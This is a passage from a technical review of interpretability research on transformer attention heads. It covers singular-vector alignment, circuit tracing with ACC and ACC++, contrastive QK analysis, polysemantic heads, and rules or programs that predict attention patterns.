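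If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ only rescales vectors, and the singular vector points exactly along the feature. If the features crowd along some direction, the singular vector turns away from that direction, because a detector pointing that way would also respond to other features. For example, if $\Sigma_X$ is ten times as large along one axis as along another, and a feature lies halfway between the two axes, the singular vector has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the feature. The singular vector still detects the feature well, but it isn't the direction that represents the feature in the residual stream.

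Real features are very unevenly spread. On a scale where 0 means perfectly even, the researchers measured values from 10 to 55 for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, depending on the layer. Their theorem about approximate alignment guarantees nothing once unevenness exceeds about 0.1 on both sides, so they tested higher values experimentally. With frozen features and unevenness close to GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

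This evidence is weaker than it seems. The experiment scored each feature by its best match among ten singular vectors in a ten-dimensional space, where even a random direction would score about 0.6. It also started with features arranged to suit the head and made them uneven along only one direction.

Alignment also fails for some features when a head has more feature pairs to detect than dimensions. In a head with five dimensions and up to ten feature pairs, the strongest pairs each kept their own singular vector, while the least important ones shared the vector with the smallest singular value. The head can't distinguish pairs that share a vector, so it may match a feature from one pair with a partner from another. A head in a language model could easily have more pairs than dimensions, since Jermyn and colleagues found about 1,000 induction features and a typical head has far fewer dimensions.

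Adding rotary position embeddings didn't prevent alignment, at least on texts of 16 tokens. The model used the slowly rotating planes for features that should match at any distance. For one pair whose match depended on distance, it used the plane that rotated at the corresponding rate.

In a real model, nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of a few features, and those features match singular vectors, a few terms of the SVD should account for its relative attention (its score for a token minus the average of the other scores). They examined Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved copies from throughout its training, on the task where the model has to answer "Mary" and not "John". In heads that earlier research had linked to this task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach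 the full relative attention. This number fell during training. Most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 also needed few singular vectors, though some heads in both models needed more.

The count can make a head look simpler than it is, because it includes only the largest terms needed to reach the total. If the terms are 5, 3, −4 and −1, the total is 3 and the count is 1, although all four terms affect the score.

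A control experiment gives better evidence that the directions matter. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were spread over many terms again, so the concentration doesn't come from a few large singular values. In fact, the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A measure that weights each direction by its squared singular value, such as effective rank, would barely count these directions.

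### Tracing what caused the attention

A short list of singular vectors doesn't show how those directions got into the residual stream. Franco and Crovella address this with a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace (a set of directions and their combinations) such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace.

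There are infinitely many subspaces to choose from, so the method considers only those made up of the head's singular vectors. It also replaces the attention weight with relative attention. The search has two steps:

1. Find the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention.
2. Split those terms among the earlier components and keep the smallest set of components that accounts for the total.

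The second step works because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. If component $c$ wrote $o_c$ at the query position, its share of the $i$-th term is, before scaling,

$$\sigma_i\, (u_i^\top o_c)(v_i^\top \tilde{x}_k)$$

where $\tilde{x}_k$ is the residual stream at the attended token minus the average over the other tokens. If one of the selected components is itself an attention head, the researchers repeat the search for that head. The result is a circuit for one prompt, obtained by running the model only once.

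The subspaces Franco and Crovella found were consistently small, and their circuits performed about as well as those that earlier studies had found by other methods. Removing the signals (what the selected components had written to the subspace) affected how well the model did the task, although it barely changed the direction of the residual stream. Franco and Crovella also describe "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". Some heads have nearly identical singular vectors, which would let one signal affect them all at once.

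Another way to avoid a dictionary is to split attention scores by component alone. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) measure how much a component's contribution to the score varies from one key position to another, so a component that raises every score equally counts for nothing, as it should. They also trace the model's answer back to the words of the prompt. In GPT-2, their method ranked the correct name as the most important word on 97% of the prompts from the Mary and John task. The method shows which components influenced the attention, but not which property of the text each one passed on.

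### Different circuits for the same task

ACC tends to select more signals than necessary. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) refines it into ACC++, which uses the attention weight instead of relative attention. In ACC++, a candidate signal is what one component has written along one singular direction. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small has about 118 earlier components and 64 directions, so there are roughly 7,500 candidates at the query position alone.

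ACC++ first estimates how much each candidate contributed to the attention weight, including its effect on competing tokens. It then removes candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates form the explanation. In the vast majority of cases they lie along one singular direction, which leaves only one direction to interpret on each side.

The test removes signals from a single head's recorded inputs without rerunning the rest of the model, so it can't show whether other heads would compensate. Removing the most important candidates first also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. The researchers acknowledge that they choose the threshold by a rule of thumb.

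The researchers used ACC++ to compare circuits on 3,000 prompts from the Mary and John task. The correct answer was the first name introduced in half of the prompts, as in "Mary and John … John gave", and the second in the other half, as in "John and Mary … John gave". Each order had 15 wordings. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many parts they shared.

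None of the three models had a single circuit for the task:

| Model | What the groups of similar circuits had in common |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | The order of the names |
| Pythia-160M | The wording of the prompt |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither consistently, with a slight tendency to follow name order |

The difference between GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M is notable because they are similar in size and architecture. The groups were sharpest when the comparison included the singular directions each circuit used, and weaker when it included only the heads and MLPs. The same heads can therefore take part for different reasons on different prompts. A method that selects among redundant signals might select different ones after a trivial change to the prompt, but random selection wouldn't produce groups that follow name order or wording.

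One name mover head in GPT-2 took part in the circuits for both name orders, but the signals it received for one order had a negative cosine similarity with those for the other. For "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is Kelly, four earlier heads wrote a feature at "Kelly" that was automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head wrote the same feature at "to", and the name mover head attended from "to" to "Kelly" because the two matched. When the answer was the name that came first, the labels were vaguer and referred to tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier part of the sentence.

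This is broadly consistent with Makelov and colleagues, who used a supervised dictionary and found that a name mover head distinguished the two names by their order. The negative cosine similarity might also have a simpler explanation than two separate mechanisms. If the query and key signals both change sign, their product stays the same, so one pair of singular vectors could select the second name on some prompts and the first name on others.

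Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task. Circuits grouped first by the structure of the prompt and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

ACC++ can also help explain where heads attend on prompts whose attribution graphs leave this out. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers traced a feature that an MLP had written at the final "is". According to its label, this feature makes a later head look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace can't show why the MLP wrote that feature, because ACC++ doesn't follow signals back through MLPs.

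The labels are the least certain part of these accounts. A singular vector comes without a label, so the researchers use language models to propose one and judge it. They report usable labels for a substantial fraction of the signals but call these labels "suggestive but not conclusive".

### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by choosing the property first. They gather many queries and pair each with two keys. One key matches the query in the chosen property and the other doesn't, but the keys are otherwise as similar as possible.

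Write $\mathbf{q} = W_Q x_q$ and $\mathbf{k} = W_K x_k$ for the query and key vectors. The product $\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top$ is a table of every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. The contrastive covariance is the average table for matching keys minus the average table for the others:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

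To see why this isolates the property, suppose that the vectors depend on the chosen property $z$ and on one other property $w$:

$$\mathbf{q} = B_z z + B_w w, \qquad \mathbf{k} = A_z z' + A_w w'$$

The primes mark the key's values. If the two properties vary independently and average to zero, the products of $z$ with $w'$ and of $w$ with $z'$ average out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top\big] = B_z\, \mathbb{E}\big[z z'^\top\big] A_z^\top + B_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[w w'^\top\big] A_w^\top$$

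The term for $w$ is the same whether or not $z$ matches, so it cancels in the subtraction and only the term for $z$ remains. For example, if $z$ is a single number that is either 1 or −1, then $z z'$ is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so $\Delta C$ is $2 B_z A_z^\top$, which has rank 1.

An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the query-side and key-side directions for the property. Lee and colleagues define the property's rank as the number of singular values needed for their squares to make up 99% of the total. Some of these directions may not affect attention. The score depends on the dot product of query and key, so a pair of directions raises it only if the two point partly the same way. If they are perpendicular, the query and key both carry the property, but the pair doesn't affect the score. The method therefore needs a test that changes the directions and measures the effect on attention.

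Lee and colleagues first tried it on small attention heads trained for the purpose. Each head received 16 items, each with two hidden properties and a label. It then received a selector that shared both properties with one of the items, and had to attend to that item and output its label. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and the researchers varied how many dimensions each property needed.

The method recovered the correct rank of both properties as long as the two ranks added up to no more than the head's dimension. When they exceeded it, the head compressed both properties and parts of one began to interact with parts of the other, which is superposition inside a single head's QK space. In one version of the task, all the heads still reached 99% accuracy, so a head can attend correctly even if its properties overlap.

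The same experiment showed that a property chosen by a researcher may not be the unit the head uses. When there was enough room, the heads split each property into separate components that varied independently. The contrast combined these components because the researchers had defined them as one property.

### Categories, order and word identity in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, whose heads have 128 dimensions. When a prompt lists items and then names a category such as fruit, certain heads attend to the items in that category. The researchers made 2,000 such prompts and chose the three heads that did this most strongly.

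They also studied prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes, as in "the jam is in box Z", and asked where one of the objects was. A model can find the jam's box by the order in which the jam was mentioned or by the word "jam" itself. To isolate order, they shuffled the objects from prompt to prompt but always asked about the same one. To isolate word identity, they changed which object was in the queried position.

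| Property | Rank |
|---|---|
| Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks, countries) | 1 |
| Order of mention | usually 2 or 3 |
| Word identity | usually 9 or 10 |

The ranks for order and word identity levelled off as the researchers included more objects, so they don't simply reflect the number of objects in the prompts. Order may need fewer dimensions than word identity because its values, unlike unrelated words, form a sequence that can lie along a curve, like the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

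The rank of 1 for categories is less informative, because the contrast nearly guarantees it. Each contrast covers a single category, so its queries should be similar. If the query were exactly constant, $\Delta C$ would be the outer product of that query and a difference between average keys, which has rank 1 whatever the head does. The result doesn't show that one dimension is enough to tell categories apart, and the researchers use all five directions to distinguish them.

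To test whether the heads use these directions, the researchers swapped part of the key between two tokens. With $V$ for the key-side directions of the property, the new key for the original token is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{k}} = \mathbf{k} + V V^\top (\mathbf{k}_{\text{other}} - \mathbf{k})$$

The other token receives the corresponding part of the original key. If the head relies on the property, its attention should move to the other token. In the small trained heads, swapping both properties moved all of the attention. In Llama, swapping the five category directions moved much but not all of it. On the box prompts, swapping either order or word identity moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order test included objects that the researchers hadn't asked about when they built the contrast, so the order directions are not specific to one word.

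Swapping random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had far less effect, and almost none on the box prompts. But this is a weak control, because five random directions out of 128 contain on average only about 4% of a vector's squared length, while the order of mention lies along the directions in which the queries and keys vary most. A random subspace that accounted for as much of that variation would have been a stricter control.

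The researchers also divided a score into parts due to order and word identity, plus a remainder. They show this for one example sentence and don't give an overall percentage for the remainder. In that example, word identity contributed more than order, perhaps because it has more dimensions. Some contributions also favoured the wrong box. This would be hard to see in the attention pattern, because the correct box can still get most of the weight.

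Contrasts can find only the properties a researcher thinks to test. Any other property the head responds to stays in the remainder without a label. It is also hard to vary only the chosen property in ordinary text. Any difference that regularly accompanies it, such as how common the words are, becomes part of $\Delta C$ and is mislabeled as the chosen property. Lee and colleagues suggest decomposing the QK space without choosing properties in advance, but expect the resulting components to be hard to label, particularly if several make the head attend to the same token.

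The SVD of a head's QK weights already provides a decomposition into directions without a feature dictionary, and contrasts could help check it. If singular vectors match features in real models, the directions for order of mention in a Llama head should lie close to two or three of that head's singular vectors, after adjusting for rotary embeddings. Checking this would test whether singular vectors align with features more directly than counting terms does.

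## Why does an explanation from one prompt fail on other text?

An explanation from one prompt can fail on other text because the same attention head may attend for different reasons there. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues studied four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across a wide range of text, including two that earlier studies had explained on a single task. An induction head behaved much as expected, but the other three did not fit a simple description.

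Their tool, HeadVis, runs a model over a large dataset and shows the passages in which a head attends most strongly, along with the tokens it attends to. It can also split any of those attention scores into feature pairs. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version in June 2026, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Researchers who find a head on one prompt can now check fairly easily what it does elsewhere.

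### One head, three jobs

One of the four came from the study of line breaks by Gurnee and colleagues. It attends from a line break to the previous one and helps the model work out how wide the line is. Luger and colleagues found that it also does two other things:

| Job | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | a line break | the previous line break |
| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
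| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The second and third jobs look alike, since both connect pieces of something that was split into tokens. To check whether the head treats them differently, the researchers collected its query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly to the residual stream. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors.

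PCA can mislead because vectors may differ along directions that don't affect the attention score, so the researchers use it to generate hypotheses rather than to test them. But nearly all the other examples they examined also fit one of the three jobs, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check whether together they reproduce the original.

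### Years up to 1986

An attention head that seems to do a simple job can have exceptions that single examples don't reveal. Haiku's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and a three-digit number. On individual examples, the top feature pair was a key feature for "1" and a query feature for the particular three digits. From these examples, a reader would naturally conclude that the head connects the two parts of any such year.

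When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 through 1986. They don't explain the cutoff. Each year has its own query feature, so the feature pair for 1776 gives no information about 1990. Someone who checked 50 of the thousand years at random would have about an even chance of missing all 13 exceptions.

Looking only at the passages in a dataset where a head attends most strongly doesn't solve this problem, because those passages won't include a year that the head ignores. To find the exceptions, you need to guess what the head should do, then test cases where it might not do it.

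### Why a head can do unrelated jobs

Many neurons are polysemantic too, but Luger and colleagues point out that heads have an option that neurons lack. An MLP neuron writes a multiple of one fixed vector:

$$\text{output} = a(x)\, w$$

A neuron that is active for both years and long words gives later layers the same vector $w$ in both cases. They can tell the two apart only by combining this neuron with others, which is superposition.

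A head's output, $W_O \sum_k A_{q,k} W_V x_k$, can point in up to $d_{\text{head}}$ independent directions. The OV circuit could write one direction when the head attends to "1" and a perpendicular one when it attends to "interpret". A later component that reads only the first direction would respond to years but not to long words, without information from any other head. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. The researchers don't know whether the line-width head works this way, because other heads might contribute to the same functions.

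A head's jobs compete for attention even when their output directions are separate, because the head has only one attention pattern per query. If a token triggers two jobs with equal scores at different positions, each position gets half the attention it would get if only its job were triggered.

The "@@" experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how such competition can cause errors. They got the idea after seeing that, on ordinary text, some of the heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes. Counting characters from "@@" makes sense in those records but not in prose, so this observation helped them find an error on the original task.

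### How common are polysemantic heads?

The best-known estimate is from 2024, when Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. They trained one autoencoder per layer on the combined outputs of its 12 heads, before multiplication by $W_O$. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

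$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the model's 144 heads, one of the researchers judged whether the ten features with the highest shares were related.

| The ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the first row. To check one of these heads without an autoencoder, the researchers wrote prompts for two tasks that its features suggested, repeating a digit from earlier in the text and completing a web address. On both tasks, removing the head harmed predictions more than removing any other head in the same layer.

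Some of the mixture could come from the autoencoders. In a random sample, about 20% of their features had no clear interpretation, and one such feature among the ten could keep a head out of the first row. If these features were spread evenly and every head had a single job, only about 11% of heads would have ten interpretable features, but more than half would have one or two exceptions. Only eight heads did, so uninterpretable features alone can't explain the result.

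The estimate also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of one head in layer 5 respond to the general subject of a text and make related words more likely. The researchers classed the head as polysemantic because some of those subjects were unrelated, but they acknowledge that it could be a single-purpose "context" head.

Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because ten features might all come from a head's most prominent job and hide the others. They also say they may have missed some single-purpose heads, so the figure isn't a strict bound. The features describe what heads write, not what makes them attend. A head could use one matching rule to copy unrelated things, or several rules to copy similar ones, so its QK circuit could have fewer or more jobs than its outputs suggest.

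### Heads named after a task

Researchers often find a head by testing a model on one task and then name it after what it appears to do there, though the name can be wrong even for that task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the resulting catalogues of named heads because they ignore polysemanticity and obscure how heads are related.

The task with Mary and John provides an example. Earlier research had found "inhibition" heads, which make name mover heads attend less to the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues took one inhibition head and one name mover head and split the part of the attention score that depended on both. They looked at the score for whichever name came second:

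- In "Mary and John … John", a query feature for a repeated name that had followed "and" interacted with key features for names after "and". This lowered attention to John, as the label "inhibition" implies.
- In "John and Mary … John", the query feature was for a repeated name that had come before "and". It interacted with the same key features, but this time the interaction raised attention to Mary.

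Eight feature pairs accounted for 62% of the variation in these contributions across 100 prompts. The head therefore inhibits the wrong name when the names appear in one order and promotes the right name when they appear in the other. An explanation based on only one order would get the sign wrong for the other.

Two heads can also look identical on one prompt and differ on another. Kissane and colleagues tested the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small on repeated random tokens, measuring the average attention to the token that had followed the earlier copy. One head gave that token about 0.7 of its attention when just one preceding token matched. The other gave it less than 0.3, but more than 0.7 once two or more tokens matched. In ordinary text with longer matches, they replaced a token so that only one still matched. The second head's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05,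 while the first head's was still 0.43. A prompt that repeats a whole phrase would not show this difference.

Narrow tasks can also make a head seem to have more jobs than it does. Researchers had found heads in GPT-2 Small that seemed to work against the correct answer, making the right name less likely in one task and opposing induction in another. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains both as the same behaviour. When the model is about to repeat an earlier word, such as "love", one of these heads attends back to that word and makes it less likely, which can make the correct word, such as "war", more likely. The study attributes at least 76.9% of that head's role on GPT-2 Small's training data to copy suppression, although it doesn't specify exactly when or how strongly the head acts. Few descriptions of heads have been tested on such a wide range of text.

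A head that helps with several tasks may be doing the same thing in each, in which case counting tasks would overstate how many functions it has. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies "general-purpose" heads, which matter for different languages, translation problems and relations between words. It suggests that what these heads write to the residual stream has something in common across the tasks.

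Labels assigned by a fixed procedure also depend on the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classified heads by their attention on the inputs under study, because a head's role depends on the inputs. The labels agreed across different samples of inputs for 77 to 87% of heads. Halving or doubling the classification thresholds changed 7 to 35% of the labels, so some of the disagreement between studies may come from using different thresholds.

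### Is selecting relevant content one job?

The second head Luger and colleagues took from earlier work was the answer-selection head, which Kamath and colleagues had studied on a multiple-choice question. None of the passages where it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question, which isn't surprising because such questions are rare in ordinary text. PCA didn't help either, because the head's vectors formed one continuous cloud.

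The feature pairs were more informative. In each example the researchers examined, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce that kind of content. The OV circuit then copied what the head attended to. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content was the correct option. The other examples included a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

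These examples follow a similar pattern but share none of their features. The query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. No number of multiple-choice questions would yield feature pairs that predict how the head behaves in the sentiment task. Someone who looked only at the feature labels could reasonably conclude that the head performs many different tasks.

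The researchers therefore compared the features as the head reads them, by multiplying each one by the head's key matrix and looking for those that ended up closest to the "correct answer" feature. Features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream can end up close together because the key matrix shrinks or discards most of the directions in which they differ.

For example, the features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. If the key matrix keeps the first number and divides the second by 10, they become $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Any query that gives a high score to one will give almost the same score to the other.

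The nearest neighbours of the "correct answer" feature mostly marked kinds of relevant content other than multiple-choice answers. The query side showed a similar pattern. But in the line-width head, all the closest neighbours of a feature for years were also about years. This suggests that the answer-selection head treats different kinds of relevance as one property, while the line-width head handles its tasks separately.

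Close neighbours are significant only if their meanings are related. If the dictionary's 10 million features were random directions in a 128-dimensional space, several would have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with any given feature by chance. Judging whether the meanings are related again depends on feature labels and on how broadly one interprets "relevant".

The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general job rather than many jobs with a common pattern, but they aren't fully convinced. They have looked closely at only a handful of examples. They also lack a description precise enough to test, since almost any token that a head attends to could count as relevant in some sense. With a clear written rule, a person or another model could search the dataset for exceptions, which would help distinguish the two possibilities.

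### A rule that passes its own test

The fourth head suppresses cities in the country named in a sentence. The first clue was a basketball passage in which the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid. They concluded that the head attends to whatever doesn't belong.

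The rule held in 98% of the test sentences about cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, which reduces attention between the two.

On ordinary text, however, the rule was much less clear. Some of the passages where the head attended strongly weren't about places at all. In others, it attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The researchers believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. The test sentences couldn't have shown this because they all had the form the rule describes.

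### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

One of the puzzling passages describes a trip to Zambia and mentions the Ivory Coast once. From "Ivory", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The phrase has no obvious connection to either country.

The largest contribution to this score came from combining "Ivory Coast" in the query with "Zambian" in the key. So the passage, like the test sentences, mentions one place that doesn't fit with the rest. But here the head attends from that place instead of to it.

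To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| The other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The low values for Zambia and its capital support the idea that the head suppresses places that belong together. But the median for other countries is less than a third of the value for the Ivory Coast, so naming a different country isn't enough to explain the original attention. Something more specific to the Ivory Coast must also contribute.

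It was still unclear why a "Zambian" feature was active on "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers ranked all the model's heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the "Zambian" features that the later head's keys read. The model was therefore storing information about Zambia at the word "a".

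Researchers call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key. Induction heads rely on it too, but there the earlier head copies information from the token immediately before, so the cause is easy to see in the text. Here the information came from a word elsewhere in the passage, so you couldn't identify the cause by looking at "a" alone.

The evidence for this link is where the earlier head attends and which directions it writes. Switching that head off and measuring whether the later head still attends to "a" would test the link more directly. If the explanation is right, removing "chikumbuso" from the passage should also reduce the attention from "Ivory" to "a", even though both words remain.

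## Can a head's routing be written as rules or as a program?

Researchers can write part of a head's routing as rules or short programs and test them on text that nobody has examined. This is harder than listing the feature pairs behind one score, because a rule also has to predict where the head won't attend. Recent rules and programs predict a good deal of attention on text similar to the text used to find them. There is much less evidence that they work on other text, and the heads that are easiest to predict are often those that do the least.

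### Rules made of word patterns

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that describe the outputs of GPT-2 Small's heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output, then searched for the patterns in the text that turn each output feature on or off. They found three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example from the first layer | How many features it covers |
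|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | The feature turns on at "then" if "If" came earlier | About 100 such rules per feature describe most features well |
| Absence | The feature turns on at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also appears | More than a quarter of features in the first layer, and more in higher layers |
| Counting | The feature is usually stronger if "games" appears several times | A few examples |

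Absence rules arise because the softmax makes tokens compete for attention. In the web-address example, "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://", but "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the output feature. It turns the feature off mainly by taking attention away from "://".

Competition also makes counting possible. Suppose the only tokens are a beginning-of-text marker that scores 3 and copies of "games" that score 2 each. One "games" gets 27% of the attention, and four together get 60%. The passages that activate a feature most strongly rarely reveal an absence rule, because they are unlikely to contain the competing word.

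To extract the rules, the researchers start with a dictionary of 24,576 input features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, they calculate how much each key feature $d_k$ would contribute if the head attended to it:

$$\text{value}(k) = u^\top W_V\, d_k$$

Here $u$ is the direction that detects the output feature. They keep the 100 key features with the highest values and, for each of these, the 100 query features that interact with it most strongly. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by interaction times value or by how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on a small sample of text. The final description is a list of alternatives. For example, one feature related to cars turns on when "vehicle" is followed by "cruise", or when "truck" is followed by "seat", among other pairs.

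The researchers tested the skip-gram rules on 100 random features per head. Half of the test passages activated the feature strongly, and the other half were random ones that didn't activate it. The researchers acknowledge that an overly broad rule can easily pass this test, because a random passage seldom resembles one that activates the feature. For example, a rule that connected the two parts of every year from 1000 to 1999 would probably do well, even though the head that Luger and colleagues examined stops at 1986. The rules also fitted less well in higher layers, where each feature needed more of them.

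The evidence for absence rules is mixed. The researchers counted a feature as having one if, according to the weights, some other input feature attracted more attention and had a negative value. With 24,576 candidates, it isn't surprising that one often qualifies. In actual text, 5 to 25% of passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the competing feature, and the output feature was weaker in those passages. For features in the first layer, each copy of the competing word added to the start of a passage weakened the output feature further. A comparison with a neutral word would have made this more convincing, since any added token takes some attention.

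The method also assumes that the same key feature attracts the attention and supplies the information the head copies. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position and copy the fact that it is an adjective. The position feature would contribute little to the output and the adjective feature would have little effect on attention, so the method could miss both. The method also treats each token as having only one relevant feature.

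### Programs written by a language model

A program can express rules that don't fit any of these forms. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write Python functions that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They gave Claude a summary of the head's attention on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They then gave it one round of feedback on the function's best and worst predictions, and kept whichever version fitted better. They produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

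They measured how well a predicted pattern matches the real one by intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of tokens, write $a$ for the real attention weight and $p$ for the predicted one. The score is the total of the smaller weights divided by the total of the larger ones:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum \min(a, p)}{\sum \max(a, p)}$$

If a head's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Since both sets of weights sum to 1, a score of 0.7 means the program matches about 82% of the head's attention.

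Hayes and colleagues then searched the programs for all of a model's heads to find the best one for each head. The paper gives two different averages for the best programs in GPT-2 and TinyLlama:

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | not given | not given |

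BERT-base, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, scored much lower. Even in the other models, many heads stayed below 0.6.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one Claude had written for another head. In TinyLlama, only about one head in 704 matched best with its own program, as expected if Claude had written the programs without seeing the heads. Some heads' own programs may have lost narrowly to a near copy, but the average gap of 0.39 is too large for that to be the whole explanation. The method seems to work mainly by producing a varied collection of programs to choose from. It is much less reliable at working out what a particular head does from examples of its attention.

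### Do the programs replace anything important?

To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with the programs' predictions in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next token poorly. When they replaced 25% of the heads, average perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%. With programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% after they replaced only 5 to 10% of the heads.

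The comparison with wrong programs shows that a bad attention pattern does a lot of damage, but not that the right program supplies useful information. A head that normally attends to the first token and adds almost nothing could cause serious errors if a program made it attend elsewhere. Deleting the heads is therefore a better comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the programs and deletion were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted.

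The researchers think this is because many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, and removing those has little effect. Programs that attend mostly to the first token are common, especially in GPT-2's early layers. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token, a program that always attends there scores 0.67. That is about as high as the average scores for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, but the program doesn't predict where the other 20% goes, and that 20% may be the only part that affects the output.

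The study compared its programs with random and uniform attention, but not with a program that always chooses the first token. Leaving the first token out of the score would show how well the programs predict the rest of the pattern and help explain why scores rise with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are more specialized, but those heads may simply put more attention on the first token.

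### What word types alone predict

A simpler way to predict attention is to use averages. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much attention each head gives, on average, from one token type to another. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "October", wherever it occurs. For a new text, they look up the averages for the types that are present and rescale them to sum to 1. Ignoring repeated tokens, the predicted attention from type $s$ to type $t$ is

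$$\hat A_{s,t} = \frac{W_{s,t}}{\sum_{t'} W_{s,t'}}$$

where $W_{s,t}$ is the average attention when both types are present. This prediction, called a mean field, ignores the order of the tokens and anything the model has inferred about them.

The researchers ranked GPT-2 Small's 144 heads by how far their average outputs for each query type departed from the prediction. A score of 0 means that the actual and predicted outputs point in the same direction. These are the scores for heads with identified roles among the 20 highest and 15 lowest:

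| Kind of head | Departure from the prediction |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads, which attend to copies of the current token | 0.00–0.08 |
| Previous-token heads | 0.05–0.10 |
| Name movers | 0.25–0.26 |
| Induction heads | 0.25–0.29 |
| Heads that move content such as the topic of a document | 0.26–0.34 |
| Heads whose output depends on position | 0.34–0.41 |

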